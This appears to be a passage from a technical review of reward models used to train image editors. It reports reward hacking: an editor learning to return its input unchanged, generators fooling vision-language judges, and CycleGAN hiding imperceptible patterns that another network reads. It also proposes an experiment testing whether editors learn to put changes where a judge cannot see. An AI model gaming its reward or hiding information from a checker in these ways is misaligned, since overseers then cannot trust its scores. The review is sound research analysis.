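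On KRIS-Bench, UnifiedReward had the opposite effect, raising preservation from 3.67 to 3.85. Li and colleagues don't explain why. The same reward can therefore improve an editor's preservation on one set of tasks and worsen it on another, so a result on one benchmark may not hold on others.

A reward model's accuracy as a judge is also a poor predictor of how training on it will affect an editor. EditScore-7B and UnifiedReward each agreed with people about 59% of the time on which of two edits preserved more, yet training with one raised the version 2 rating and training with the other lowered it sharply. RationalRewards was the most accurate of the five existing models, at 65%, but caused the second-largest fall. Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its mistakes all favour the same kind of change. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many rounds of training, but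 a consistent preference for smoother skin or a tidier background pushes the editor in the same direction every round.

These drops don't prove that the reward models failed to detect the changes. A reward model might detect a different background and not lower its score, or even raise it. Several of these models also score things other than preservation, and a reward for overall quality can reasonably be higher for an image that preserves less but carries out the requested edit better. Li and colleagues don't say which of each model's scores they used as the reward, and they didn't ask the models to list what had changed.

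PreserveReward's gains are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used its preservation score as the reward and mention no separate reward for following instructions. They tested the editor only on preservation, not on instruction following, so it might have improved partly by editing less. The GEdit-Bench rating partly addresses this, since it gives full marks to an edit that is both minimal and effective. In the examples they show, the editor also still carries out the request.

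The last problem is that the scorer, GPT-6.1-Sol, is a vision-language model like the reward models. If it misses the same changes they do, an editor could start smoothing every face without lowering its rating. The published gains therefore show better preservation only of the details GPT-6.1-Sol detects.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows that automatic judges can distort a comparison by favouring images that a similar checker helped to produce. It compares a single image from a text-to-image generator trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 images from the untrained version, as chosen by a vision-language model. People who checked images for 398 prompts found the trained generator correct 5.5 percentage points more often. A second vision-language model, from a different developer, found no gap because it accepted more of the mistakes made by the model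 that chose the images. A judge based on object detection, like the reward used in training, found a gap almost twice as large as people did.

A pixel comparison outside the edited region, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on their own editor, would have been a useful second check in the comparison of seven rewards. Human raters could also have helped by comparing the trained editors' results with the sources and looking specifically for unrequested changes.

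### An editor that learned to copy

A reward can also fail when the judge sees the picture perfectly well. Zhao and colleagues trained an editor with FIRM-Edit-8B, which scores *execution* (how well the edit follows the instruction) and *consistency* (how well it preserves the rest). They converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and gave them equal weight:

reward = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency

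When the reward averages scores for execution and consistency, an editor asked to add a hat gets 0.5 for returning the source image unchanged (0 for execution, 1 for consistency). It gets 0.45 for adding a decent hat (0.6) but disturbing the face and the wall (0.3). Adding the hat without changing anything else would score higher than either, but it is much harder to do reliably than copying the image. Zhao and colleagues found that the editor learned to return images nearly identical to its inputs.

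Giving execution a weight of 0.6 helped but didn't solve the problem. They therefore changed the formula so that an edit earns nothing for consistency unless it also follows the instruction:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

An unchanged picture now scores 0 and the flawed hat scores 0.43. Zhao and colleagues call this *consistency-modulated execution*. In the table, E stands for execution and C for consistency. GEdit-Bench scores are out of 10 and ImgEdit scores are out of 5.

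| Reward | Semantic consistency (GEdit-Bench) | Visual quality (GEdit-Bench) | Overall (GEdit-Bench) | Overall (ImgEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6E + 0.4C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| E × (0.6 + 0.4C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The editor that copied its input had the highest visual quality, presumably because the source images already looked natural. It would also have done very well on a test that measured only preservation. Its failure shows up in the semantic consistency score only because that score includes whether the edit followed the instruction.

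These runs used DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO. DiffusionNFT also generates 16 candidates for each instruction but uses their rewards differently. The incentive to copy comes from the reward formula, so it would also exist under GRPO.

The new formula favours following the instruction over preserving the rest of the picture. An edit that follows the instruction perfectly but ruins everything else scores 0.6, while one that half follows it and preserves everything else scores 0.5. The formula also can't correct a consistency score that is too high. If the judge misses a smoothed face and gives the edit full marks for consistency, the edit still gets the whole bonus.

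Chen and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained FLUX.1 Kontext with EditScore's ratings for instruction following and consistency as two separate rewards. The editor's average score on EditScore itself fell from 5.21 before training to 3.78 after. Adding the two rewards together may have encouraged copying again, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues combined their own two rewards in the same way and the average rose to 5.88.

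Editors that were never trained on such a reward can also look consistent because they change little, as GLM-Image did. Jiang and colleagues call this the "under-editing" trap and give Bagel as their other example. Bagel ranked 14th of 16 editors for following instructions but 10th for consistency, ahead of all three versions of Qwen-Image-Edit. A developer who selected or trained editors on consistency alone would have preferred Bagel to several much more useful editors.

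### A generator that hid information in its pictures

The clearest case of a model putting its changes where people can't see them involves no judge of edits. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a pair of networks, one that turned aerial photographs into street maps and another that turned maps into aerial photographs.

The networks were trained to meet two requirements. Each map or photograph they produced had to pass as real to another network trained to detect fakes. A photograph turned into a map and back again also had to match the original, pixel for pixel. The designers hoped the second requirement would make the map record what was in the photograph.

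A street map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a photograph. It shows where a building is, but not the colour of its roof. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly perfect. In one case, the reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the roof was plain grey in the intermediate map.

Chu and colleagues found the missing information in the map. When they strongly increased the contrast, areas that had looked plain turned out to contain a fine pattern. They then tested what the pattern did:

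- Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could.
- Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Smoother noise, which varied gradually across the map, had little effect. The information was therefore mostly in the fine detail and not in the visible map.
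- Adding a tree to the photograph in two different places produced two faint changes in the map. When Chu and colleagues added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees.

The training goal penalised every lost detail and any map that looked unreal, and a faint pattern avoided both penalties. Nobody had designed the networks to hide anything. People couldn't see the pattern, but this was a by-product, since they played no part in the training.

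This result shows that training can produce changes too faint for people to see that still have a large effect on another network. An editor trained with GRPO differs in two ways. The two translation networks learned together, so one could get better at writing the pattern while the other got better at reading it, whereas an editor's reward model usually stays fixed. The first network's training also used information about how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. The editor gets only one score for each finished picture, which makes it much harder to find a precise pattern that raises the score.

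### Drift and exploitation

A reward that misses changes could affect an editor in two ways. In *drift*, an unrequested change becomes more common because its result scores well or because it tends to accompany better edits. In *exploitation*, the editor adapts to the weaknesses of a particular judge, for example by making changes in places or forms that the judge misses. Reinforcing high-scoring edits would be enough to produce either effect, even if the editor has no model of the judge.

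The evidence for drift is fairly good. Training with some rewards made Qwen-Image-2.1 worse at preservation on two benchmarks, and OmniGen2's edits became slightly less similar to their sources when a general model provided the reward. Studies of image generators report more obvious cases. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, a 2026 paper on a new kind of reward model, long training led a generator to add people the prompt hadn't mentioned and to make its images look more like animation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on every type of reward it examined produced unrealistic artifacts that still scored highly.

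Editors trained on a reward that misses changes don't always drift. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) trained editors with rewards made for text-to-image generators, which score a picture against a description of what it should show. The resulting editors were competitive at preserving the source, even though such rewards aren't designed to compare two pictures. This fits the hat example, in which a change that the reward ignores stays about as common as before. Another possible reason is that a good description mentions much of what should be preserved.

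Some kinds of exploitation have certainly happened. The editor that learned to copy exploited a formula. Zhao and colleagues also trained an image generator with a reward only for following the prompt, and for short prompts that only named an object, it learned to draw the object as a black shadow. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a method that doesn't train the generator but searches each time for a picture that satisfies a vision-language judge. It shows that the search can end with pictures that fool the judge, using an example in which the judge had to confirm that a clock showed 4:45.

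None of this shows an editor learning to put unrequested changes where its judge misses them. Chen and colleagues name exploitation of the judge as a risk of their method, but they don't report observing it. There is also some reason to expect drift more often than exploitation, because GRPO can reinforce a change only if it appears in the group of candidates, and smoother skin will appear there far more often than a pattern tailored to one judge's blind spot. In Bhatnagar's results with image generators, training likewise mostly made rare results common. The trained generator solved 20 prompts that the untrained one had failed in 128 attempts each, but the untrained one solved half of those when given 1,024 attempts.

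An experiment could test for exploitation directly by giving the judge a known blind spot:

1. Count the unrequested changes in each part of the picture before training, using aligned pixel comparisons and careful human raters instead of the judge.
2. Train the editor with a judge that always sees the left third of both pictures covered in grey.
3. Count the changes again in the same way.
4. Repeat the training from the same starting point with the right third covered instead.

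If changes became rarer in the visible part but stayed as common as before in the covered part, the editor would just not have been penalized for changes there. Most of the remaining changes would be in the covered part, but training wouldn't have added any. If changes in the covered part became more common than before training, and the increase switched sides when the cover did, the editor would have learned to make changes where the judge couldn't see them. Nobody seems to have published a test like this for an image editor.

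## Rewards that measure change outside the edited region

If a vision-language judge misses changes to the background, a developer can have it score only the requested change and compare pixels everywhere else. In *CoCoEdit*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-32B rate how well 100,000 edits preserved the background. They gave the model a map of the edited region and told it to be strict about pixels, but its ratings had almost no correlation (0.04) with PSNR over the same background. Some edits with very low PSNR got a 9 or 10 out of 10. Some of those high ratings may have been fair, because PSNR also falls after shifts nobody would see. Still, training on such ratings would do little to keep an editing model from changing the background.

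### Finding the region to leave alone

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-GRPO*, locate the background automatically:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes a short description of the target, such as "the hat".
2. A segmentation model, SAM 3, marks the target's pixels in the source image. These pixels form a *mask*.
3. SAM 3 does the same in the edited image.
4. The program joins the two masks and treats every pixel outside them as background.
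5. It compares the background in the two pictures and converts the result into a score.

Both masks are needed because an added hat appears only in the edited image and a removed hat only in the source. *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a paper on detecting edits, similarly has reviewers check that the mask for a removal includes the area the editor filled in, and that the mask for a move includes the object's old and new positions.

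*Agent Banana* (2026) identifies the background without a segmentation model. It computes the difference between the original and edited images at every pixel, picks the threshold that best separates large differences from small ones, and counts only the pixels below it as background. The pixels where a cup vanished would probably be above the threshold, so the program would treat them as part of the edit and not penalise the change.

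### Two rewards for two regions

Xu and colleagues give each edit two scores. The first measures how well it carries out the instruction:

semantic reward = 4 × VLM score + 1 × CLIP direction

The VLM score runs from 0 to 5. The program averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the single number the model would write. If the model assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. This makes ties less common. The CLIP term measures whether the picture's embedding moved in the direction of the instruction's embedding.

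The second score uses only the background:

locality reward = 4 × (1 − L1) + 2 × SSIM − 1 × LPIPS

L1 is the average absolute difference between matching pixels.

GRPO would normally add the two rewards and reinforce or discourage the whole picture. Xu and colleagues instead calculate a separate advantage for each reward. The semantic advantage adjusts only the denoising inside the mask, and the locality advantage adjusts only the denoising outside it. In the earlier example, repainted walls became more common because they tended to appear with good hats. With separate advantages, a good hat no longer reinforces the repainting, and repainting the wall lowers the locality reward. The separation isn't complete, because the same network weights produce both regions.

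The team trained two editors this way and compared them with versions trained by Edit-R1, an earlier method whose reward comes from a vision-language model that scores the whole picture. A background pixel counts as unchanged if its differences in red, green and blue add up to less than 20 levels.

| Editor and training | Background pixels unchanged | Background PSNR | Overall score (GEdit-Bench) |
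|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, untrained | 57.6% | 22.4 dB | 6.04 |
| with Edit-R1 | 52.0% | 19.5 dB | 6.84 |
| with Edit-GRPO | 60.3% | 22.9 dB | 6.34 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, untrained | 56.7% | 21.6 dB | 7.70 |
| with Edit-R1 | 51.0% | 20.5 dB | 7.77 |
| with Edit-GRPO | 63.0% | 23.1 dB | 7.83 |

Edit-R1 raised the overall score but damaged the background in both editors. Edit-GRPO improved both the overall score and background preservation, but for FLUX.1 Kontext its gain in the overall score was less than half of Edit-R1's. With Edit-GRPO, well over a third of background pixels still changed.

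The preservation figures are also not a fully independent test of the editor. The evaluation uses the same masking method as the training, and PSNR and the share of unchanged pixels closely resemble the L1 term in the reward. The figures show that the editor learned to preserve what the reward measures and that this carried over to new images. Xu and colleagues report no human ratings, so it isn't clear that people would notice the difference.

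They also trained FLUX.1 Kontext with parts of the method removed:

| Reward used | Background pixels unchanged | Background PSNR | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic only | 52.5% | 21.2 dB | 6.44 |
| Locality only | 64.1% | 24.5 dB | 5.09 |
| Both, added together | 57.9% | 22.8 dB | 6.15 |
| Both, separated by region | 60.3% | 22.9 dB | 6.34 |

When trained with only the locality reward, the editor got worse at editing, much like the one that learned to copy its input. Separating the rewards by region worked better than adding them together, although PSNR barely changed. Most of the gain from the locality reward came from L1. Adding LPIPS and SSIM to the semantic reward raised the share of unchanged pixels by only one percentage point, to 53.5%, and then adding L1 raised it to 60.3%.

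CoCoEdit offers better evidence that people can see an improvement. Wu and colleagues' similarity reward is the average of SSIM and PSNR over the background, with PSNR divided by 40 dB and capped at 1. When they gave this reward the same weight as the VLM's score, the editor stopped editing, so they weighted similarity at 0.2 and the VLM's score at 0.8. They also added a direct penalty on background changes in the compressed latent. For Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, training on the VLM's score alone gave a background PSNR of 18.2 dB. The similarity reward raised it to 20.2 dB, and the background penalty raised it to 22.6 dB. A second penalty, for changing the target too little, lowered PSNR by 0.3 dB but produced the best edits.

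LPIPS and DINO similarity improved too, although neither was part of the reward. Thirty volunteers, most of them computer vision researchers, then ranked four versions of the editor on 100 pictures. The CoCoEdit version had an average rank of 1.4, against 2.7 for the untrained editor and 3.3 for the Edit-R1 version. The volunteers could see the mask, so they knew where to look for damage. Each ranking combined the edit's success and its consistency, so the results don't show how much consistency contributed to the ranking.

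Scores from the two papers aren't comparable. On GEdit-Bench, Wu and colleagues measured a background PSNR of 24.2 dB for untrained FLUX.1 Kontext and 19.5 dB for untrained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, a gap of 4.7 dB. Xu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.8 dB between the same two editors on the same benchmark. The two groups drew their masks differently and excluded different kinds of edit.

### The same idea as a benchmark

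*GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses masks to compare finished editing models on 1,080 edits of 856 photographs and illustrations. GPT-4 names the target of each edit, two vision models locate and outline it, and a person checks the mask. The edited image is then aligned with the source, and the mean squared error is computed outside the mask. The errors are rescaled so that the largest in the benchmark scores 0 and the smallest scores 1, so one edit with a very large error can push all the other scores close to 1.

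OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 carried out 85% of the requests but had a background PSNR of only 13.4 dB. OneDiffusion had the highest background PSNR, 26.2 dB, but carried out 30% of the requests. Qian and colleagues report the two results separately so that a high score on one does not obscure a low score on the other.

Four people also rated 100 edits by each of nine editors, a group that didn't include GPT-Image-1. The masked scores ranked the editors in nearly the same order as the people did, with rank correlations from 0.83 for the rescaled error to 0.95 for CLIP similarity. That supports using the scores to rank editors of very different quality. Using them as a reward is harder, because a reward must rank several edits of one picture by one editor, and averages over 100 edits don't show whether the scores can do that.

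### Why a mask does not cure dilution

A mask removes the requested change from the comparison, but the remaining background is usually most of the picture. In the earlier example of a 32-pixel cup that changes by 100 levels, masking out a tenth of the picture lowers PSNR only from 38.2 dB to 37.8 dB.

L1 gives the changed cup even less weight than PSNR does, because it doesn't square the differences. Brightening the whole picture by 4 levels, the other edit in that example, lowers the L1 reward about 41 times as much as altering the cup does. The share of unchanged pixels falls by only 0.1 percentage points when the cup changes. Xu and colleagues' best-preserving term therefore discourages broad drift well but barely penalizes a missing cup.

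Scoring the worst tile, as with the 32-pixel blocks earlier, fixes this even when the tile is larger than the cup. In a tile of 64 by 64 pixels that contains the cup, a quarter of the pixels have changed:

- MSE in the tile = 100² / 4 = 2,500
- PSNR in the tile = 10 × log₁₀(255² / 2,500) = 14.2 dB

That is still far below the 36.1 dB of the slightly brighter picture. If the cup sits on the corner where four tiles meet, each tile contains a quarter of it and the worst score is 20.2 dB. Tiles that overlap by half avoid this, since one of them always contains the whole cup.

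Tiles also help detect fainter changes. The lightened face in the earlier example lowered PSNR by only 0.07 dB over the whole redrawn picture, but by 7 dB in its own tile. None of the mask-based rewards described here scores an image by its worst tile. That training signal would be noisier than an average because the score would depend on a single tile, so averaging the worst few might work better.

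### The noise floor

A picture of this size has 256 such tiles, and one of them may score badly even after a clean edit, because the encoder and decoder alter pixels even when the editor changes nothing. Libman and colleagues measured this by passing 179 unedited pictures repeatedly through several encoder-decoder pairs. The table gives the PSNR against the original.

| Encoder and decoder | After 5 passes | After 15 | After 25 |
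|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 22.1 dB | 13.4 dB | 9.6 dB |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 26.5 dB | 19.5 dB | 14.8 dB |
| FLUX.2 | 29.9 dB | 20.0 dB | 15.0 dB |
| FLUX.2, modified to prevent build-up | 35.0 dB | 33.1 dB | 32.0 dB |

The last row gives the best estimate of the loss from a single pass, because nearly all the loss in the modified version happens on the first pass. A PSNR of 35 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 levels per pixel. With a stricter threshold, every picture would count as damaged. A developer could allow for this loss by passing the source through the same encoder and decoder before comparing it with the edit. Wu and colleagues' penalty avoids the decoder by comparing latents.

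The editing network also causes drift. Libman and colleagues repeated the earlier ten-round test on a version of FLUX.2, telling it each time to leave the picture unchanged. The LPIPS distance reached 0.41. It still reached 0.34 when they passed the latent from one round to the next without decoding it.

They used runs like these to set thresholds for a tool that undoes small changes after each edit. The drift was about three times as strong in the coarsest detail as in the finest, so they gave each level of detail its own threshold and adjusted it to each picture. Emu Edit, an older editor, used one fixed threshold for every pixel, so it couldn't treat coarse and fine detail differently.

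Of the two baselines, a training reward should subtract only the error of the editor's encoder and decoder, which the editor can't avoid. Network drift is itself an unrequested change that training should reduce, so the reward should penalize it. Subtracting drift still helps when looking for a missing cup.

### Changes that a mask misjudges

When an editor adds a dog, the dog's shadow usually falls outside the mask. A shadow of 200 by 150 pixels that darkens the ground by 60 levels would lower the L1 reward about 18 times as much as the altered cup would, so an editor could raise its locality reward by leaving the shadow out.

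Wu and colleagues widen their masks, mainly to make room for new objects with a different shape. The wider mask also covers a shadow at the dog's feet, but not a long evening shadow, and it exempts any unrequested change close to the target from the penalty. *I2I-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate score for physical plausibility. A vision-language model writes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new object's shadow points the right way, and then answers them. Used as a second reward, this score could offset but not remove the penalty for a correct shadow. Li and colleagues drop the fixed mask and have their reward model determine from the instruction and the scene which changes were necessary, so the result again depends on what a model detects.

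Edits to the whole picture, such as a new artistic style, leave no unedited region to measure, so researchers usually exclude them. Xu and colleagues leave changes of style, tone and text out of their preservation tests, along with any edit whose background covers less than 5% of the picture. Wu and colleagues trained only on local edits and found that performance on restyling mostly held steady or improved. Libman and colleagues' tool weakened all six whole-picture edits they tried and almost completely reversed a change of style.

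Xu and colleagues also discard edits whose mask covers less than 1% of the picture, because this usually means that SAM 3 failed to find the target. But most of the small objects that Hong and colleagues collected are below that size. Wu and colleagues' filter for training examples also favours large, central targets, so both their paper and Xu and colleagues' contain little about edits to small objects.

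A small shift in the edited image counts as damage along every edge. Before measuring, Qian and colleagues match distinctive points in the two images, then slide, rotate, stretch or skew the edited one to align them. This corrects a shift of a pixel or two, but it also means that a visible change in the crop goes unpenalized. SSIM also has a problem at the mask's edge, where its window includes part of the requested change. *Efficient and Faithful High-Resolution Image Editing with Sparse Cross-Resolution Denoising* (2026) leaves out a border as wide as the window's radius, and Wu and colleagues use only the background pixels in each window.

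Changes inside the mask don't affect the locality reward. If the instruction is to put a hat on a woman, the language model may name the woman as the target. The mask then covers her face, and the editor can replace it without lowering the reward. When Mischa Anouk Smith asked for a dog, her face would have been outside the mask, so the reward would have measured the change to it, though whiter teeth cover very few pixels. The editor can also enlarge the exempt area by making the hat bigger, because one of the two masks comes from its own output. *SatEdit* (2026) has a similar weakness. It divides the change outside the mask by the change inside it, so doubling the change inside halves the leakage score.

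Wu and colleagues found that their trained editor sometimes smoothed away the folds and pattern of clothes, or the tiles of a roof, when asked to change the colour. I2I-Bench checks for this kind of damage by comparing DINOv3 features of the subject inside the mask before and after the edit. The score also falls when the requested change alters the subject's appearance. A face recognition network would be less sensitive to a change such as a new hat, but it can't check subjects without faces, such as a roof.

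## Judges trained to look for unrequested changes

A vision-language model could handle the changes that a mask misjudges, but general models often fail to detect them. In 2026 four research groups trained smaller models specifically to judge how much of a picture an edit had preserved. This training takes thousands of labelled edits, often hundreds of thousands. People can't check that many carefully, so most of the labels came from similarity metrics or other models.

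### PVC-Judge

PVC-Judge, which Jiang and colleagues released in March 2026, takes a source image, an instruction and two edits, and picks the edit that preserved more. The team took up to 1,500 requests for each kind of task and had seven editors carry out each one, which gave about 180,000 edited images. For edits to an object or a person, a program then turned these into labelled pairs:

1. A language model picks the target out of the instruction. A vision-language model locates it in the source image for a removal, in the edited image for an addition, and in both for a replacement.
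2. Outside the target, the program computes SSIM, LPIPS and a score that compares CLIP's features patch by patch.
3. Inside the target, the metrics depend on the request. For a change of colour, the program applies SSIM to lightness alone, so the new colour costs nothing but a lost fold does. For people, it compares face, hair and body separately and leaves out whichever one the user asked to change.
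4. The program takes one main metric for each region and rescales it against the other edits of the same request. The top 30% of edits become winners and the bottom 30% losers.
5. It keeps a pair only if the winner is better in one region and no worse in the other, and if most of the remaining metrics agree.

Gemini 3 Pro chose the winners for edits to the whole picture, such as a new style. The two methods produced about 128,000 pairs, which the team used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B.

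PVC-Judge agreed with the experts on 81.82% of the pairs in VCReward-Bench, up from 73.07% before training. Accuracy rose from 67% to 87% on colour changes but slipped from 76.2% to 75.7% on requests to beautify a portrait, where a judge has to tell a flattering edit from one that produces a different face. On the older collection by Luo and colleagues, accuracy on portrait edits of this kind rose from 85% to 90%, so the slip may be due to chance.

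Some of the judge's likely weaknesses follow from its metrics. When the request is to add, remove or replace an object, no metric covers the inside of the target region. Outside it, the metrics have the same problems as the mask-based rewards. A missing cup would decide few of the training pairs, and an edit that leaves out a shadow can score higher than one that draws it correctly. Jiang and colleagues warn that the networks behind the metrics may pass on their biases.

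A judge that compares two edits can also change its verdict when their order is swapped. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested this on five general judges. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of one model's verdicts, while repeating the question in the same order reversed only 10.5%. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often PVC-Judge changes its answer when the order is swapped.

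### SpatialReward and attention collapse

In *SpatialReward*, Long, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace many inaccurate scores to a fault they call *attention collapse*. A vision-language model's attention weights show how much it draws on each image patch as it generates each word. Long and colleagues argue that an ordinary judge's attention to the source image falls mostly on a few uninformative patches, so it evaluates the edited image without comparing it with the source. In one of their examples, EditScore missed that a doctor's mask had vanished and a patient's pose had changed.

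They measured this on 776 edits. For each picture, they averaged the attention weights from the model's last five layers and laid them over a 24-by-24 grid. They then computed the entropy, H = −Σ A log A, where A is the share of attention on each square. Low entropy means a few squares get most of the attention.

| | Baseline judge | SpatialReward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the source image | 2.88 | 5.71 |
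| Attention on the top tenth of the squares | 84% | 37% |
| Gap in entropy between source and edited image | 3.48 | 1.16 |

If these are natural logarithms, the baseline's attention to the source was as narrow as an even spread over 18 of the 576 squares, compared with about 300 for SpatialReward.

The measurements clearly show that the two models distribute their attention differently, but they are weaker evidence that collapse causes the missed changes. The baseline may have compared the pictures in an earlier layer. By the same calculation, its attention to the edited image was almost completely even, which doesn't look like close inspection either. A fourth measure is confusing because the main text presents a higher correlation between attention maps for different edits as an improvement, but the appendix says that a low correlation is better.

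SpatialReward addresses the problem by locating the edit before judging it. The model first writes the coordinates of boxes around the edited objects, then an explanation that refers to each box and to the whole picture, and finally ratings from 0 to 25 in the VIEScore format.

The judge's 260,000 training examples came from other models. Qwen3-VL-235B drew the boxes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored most edits of people, and GPT-5 scored edits of other objects. Long and colleagues then trained the judge with reinforcement learning on 7,000 hard cases, with Gemini 3 Flash checking the answers.

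On the preservation questions in Luo and colleagues' collection, SpatialReward agreed with people 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for EditScore and 66.9% for GPT-5. It agreed with people more often on which edit was better overall. On that question, a version trained without boxes agreed 74.3% of the time, one that drew boxes 76.1%, and one that also referred to the boxes in its explanation 77.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised agreement to 80.3%. Long and colleagues don't report these steps for preservation alone, so it isn't clear how much the boxes help with unrequested changes.

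The boxes might even do harm. The prompt asks where the editing occurred, and a judge that draws a box only around the new hat will examine the hat closely and give the rest of the picture one general check. The eyeglasses experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests how this can go wrong for people.

A badly placed box may also lead a judge to a confident mistake. *Seeing the Edit* tested models that, unlike SpatialReward, have no source image to compare with. They look at a single photo, decide whether it has been edited and cite a region as evidence. The researchers took real photos that one model had wrongly called edited, erased the cited region and asked again. The model reversed 68% of its verdicts, compared with 37% when they erased a region of the same shape elsewhere. Its verdicts depended on the cited regions even though the original photos were unedited.

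### The reward model in *Trust Your Critic*

Zhao and colleagues noticed that vision-language models describe the differences between two pictures better than they judge an edit. They therefore had a model write the differences down before anyone asked it for a score:

1. A vision-language model sees the two pictures, without the instruction, and describes the obvious differences.
2. It compares them again in detail, covering the number of objects and their shape, texture and position. The program merges the two descriptions.
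3. A second call supplies the pictures, the merged description and the instruction, and asks for an *execution* score from 1 to 5. The prompt tells the model to ignore any change that nobody requested.
4. A separate call supplies the same material and asks for a *consistency* score from 1 to 5. This prompt tells the model to ignore whether the edit succeeded.

Leaving the instruction out of the first two steps is sensible because the model then has no requested change to focus on. Zhao and colleagues collected about 370,000 scores this way and trained FIRM-Edit-8B to predict them from the pictures and the instruction, without the list of differences. The trained judge also writes a short explanation. The researchers do not report how much the list improved the training scores.

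The consistency rubric scores edits by their number of faults. An edit with only the required changes gets a 5, and one with a single significant unrequested change still gets a 4. An otherwise perfect edit that gives someone a different face could therefore score 4, which lowers the reward by at most a tenth under the formula Zhao and colleagues chose.

The rubric exempts physical consequences of the request, such as wet ground after adding rain. It also exempts small differences in sharpness, blur, noise, colour temperature, lighting and saturation, so even a judge that learned the rubric perfectly would not penalize slightly smoothed skin or a faint tint.

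On 256 edits that experts had scored for consistency, FIRM-Edit-8B was off by 0.73 points on average. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, was off by 1.12, and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.57. But 238 of the 256 expert scores were 3, 4 or 5, so a program that always answered 4 would be off by only 0.76. Almost all of FIRM-Edit-8B's improvement over Qwen3-VL-8B could come from learning the usual range of scores. Its execution scores are more convincing, because they were off by 0.53, while always answering 4 would be off by 0.95.

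### PreserveReward

PreserveReward, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, judges only preservation. It takes the full source and edited images and the instruction, writes an explanation, and gives a score from 0 to 25. During training, it also learns from two *teachers*, slowly updated copies of the same model that are given extra images. The *local teacher* gets matching close-up crops from before and after the edit, and the *joint teacher* gets both the crops and the full images. The crops should reveal a changed texture or face, and the full images should help the model decide whether the instruction explains the change.

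Only the student writes an explanation. At each word, the program computes a teacher's probabilities for the possible words at that point, given the teacher's extra pictures. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets some of the benefit of the close-ups without needing them later.

A teacher with better pictures can still give bad scores. Each training example therefore has a reference score, y, and the program adjusts the teacher's probability for each possible score, q(s), before the student learns from it:

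adjusted q(s) ∝ q(s) × exp(−λ × ((s − y) / 25)²)

The program raises λ until the teacher's expected squared error is at most 0.01 on a scale where the full range is 1, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 points out of 25. If the teacher is already that accurate, λ stays at 0 and nothing changes. For each batch of examples, the program also picks the teacher whose lesson better fits the reference scores, or neither if both conflict with them.

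Li and colleagues trained a 9B version with parts of the method missing and tested each on the consistency part of Luo and colleagues' collection:

| Version | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8% |
| Reference scores only | 67.3% |
| With the local teacher | 72.4% |
| With the joint teacher | 73.5% |
| Both teachers, scores not adjusted | 74.2% |
| Both teachers, no choice between them | 75.9% |
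| Full method | 80.6% |

Ordinary training on reference scores produced two-thirds of the rise from 39.8% to 80.6%, though part of that gain may reflect fewer ties. The teachers and the adjustments added another 13 points. When each teacher was used alone, the local teacher did better on requests to rearrange a scene, and the joint teacher did better on requests to change something's appearance. The design would suggest the opposite, although these categories describe the request and not the damage.

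A 27B version reached 84.7%, two points above GPT-6.1-Sol. It also scored 84.6% on EditReward-Compass, one of two collections not used in its training. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduced that collection, for which the editors ran with added randomness so that the pairs would resemble those a reward model has to rank during reinforcement learning.

### Closer views, lists and separate scores

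Three papers between them report results for all four judges on the consistency part of Luo and colleagues' collection. EditScore's results are close in all three, which again suggests that the tests are comparable.

| Judge | Answer it gives | Main source of its labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVC-Judge | The better of two edits | Similarity metrics | 82.4% |
| PreserveReward-9B | Explanation and a score out of 25 | Existing scores, mostly a model's | 80.6% |
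| SpatialReward | Boxes, explanation and scores out of 25 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | Explanation and scores out of 5 | A model with a list of differences | 53.7% |

The order of the judges only partly reflects their training. PVC-Judge, SpatialReward and FIRM-Edit-8B all started from Qwen3-VL-8B. Without further training, that model got 72.3% by comparing edits, but only 24.3% when Long and colleagues had it score them one by one. Training added 10 percentage points for PVC-Judge, which compares edits, and 43 for SpatialReward, which scores them individually. FIRM-Edit-8B has only five scores to choose from, so it probably ties more often, and the people who labelled this collection may have counted changes in colour and texture that its rubric exempts.

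There is reasonable evidence that looking closer helps. Training on close-ups improved PreserveReward, and boxes improved SpatialReward's overall judgments. But none of the four judges gets an enlarged crop when it is in use. SpatialReward writes coordinates, and PreserveReward relies on what it learned from the crops. Neither method can recover an object, such as a cup, that is too small for the encoder to capture. The zooming tools that Hong and colleagues gave their judge do supply an enlarged image during judging, but they make the reward slower to compute.

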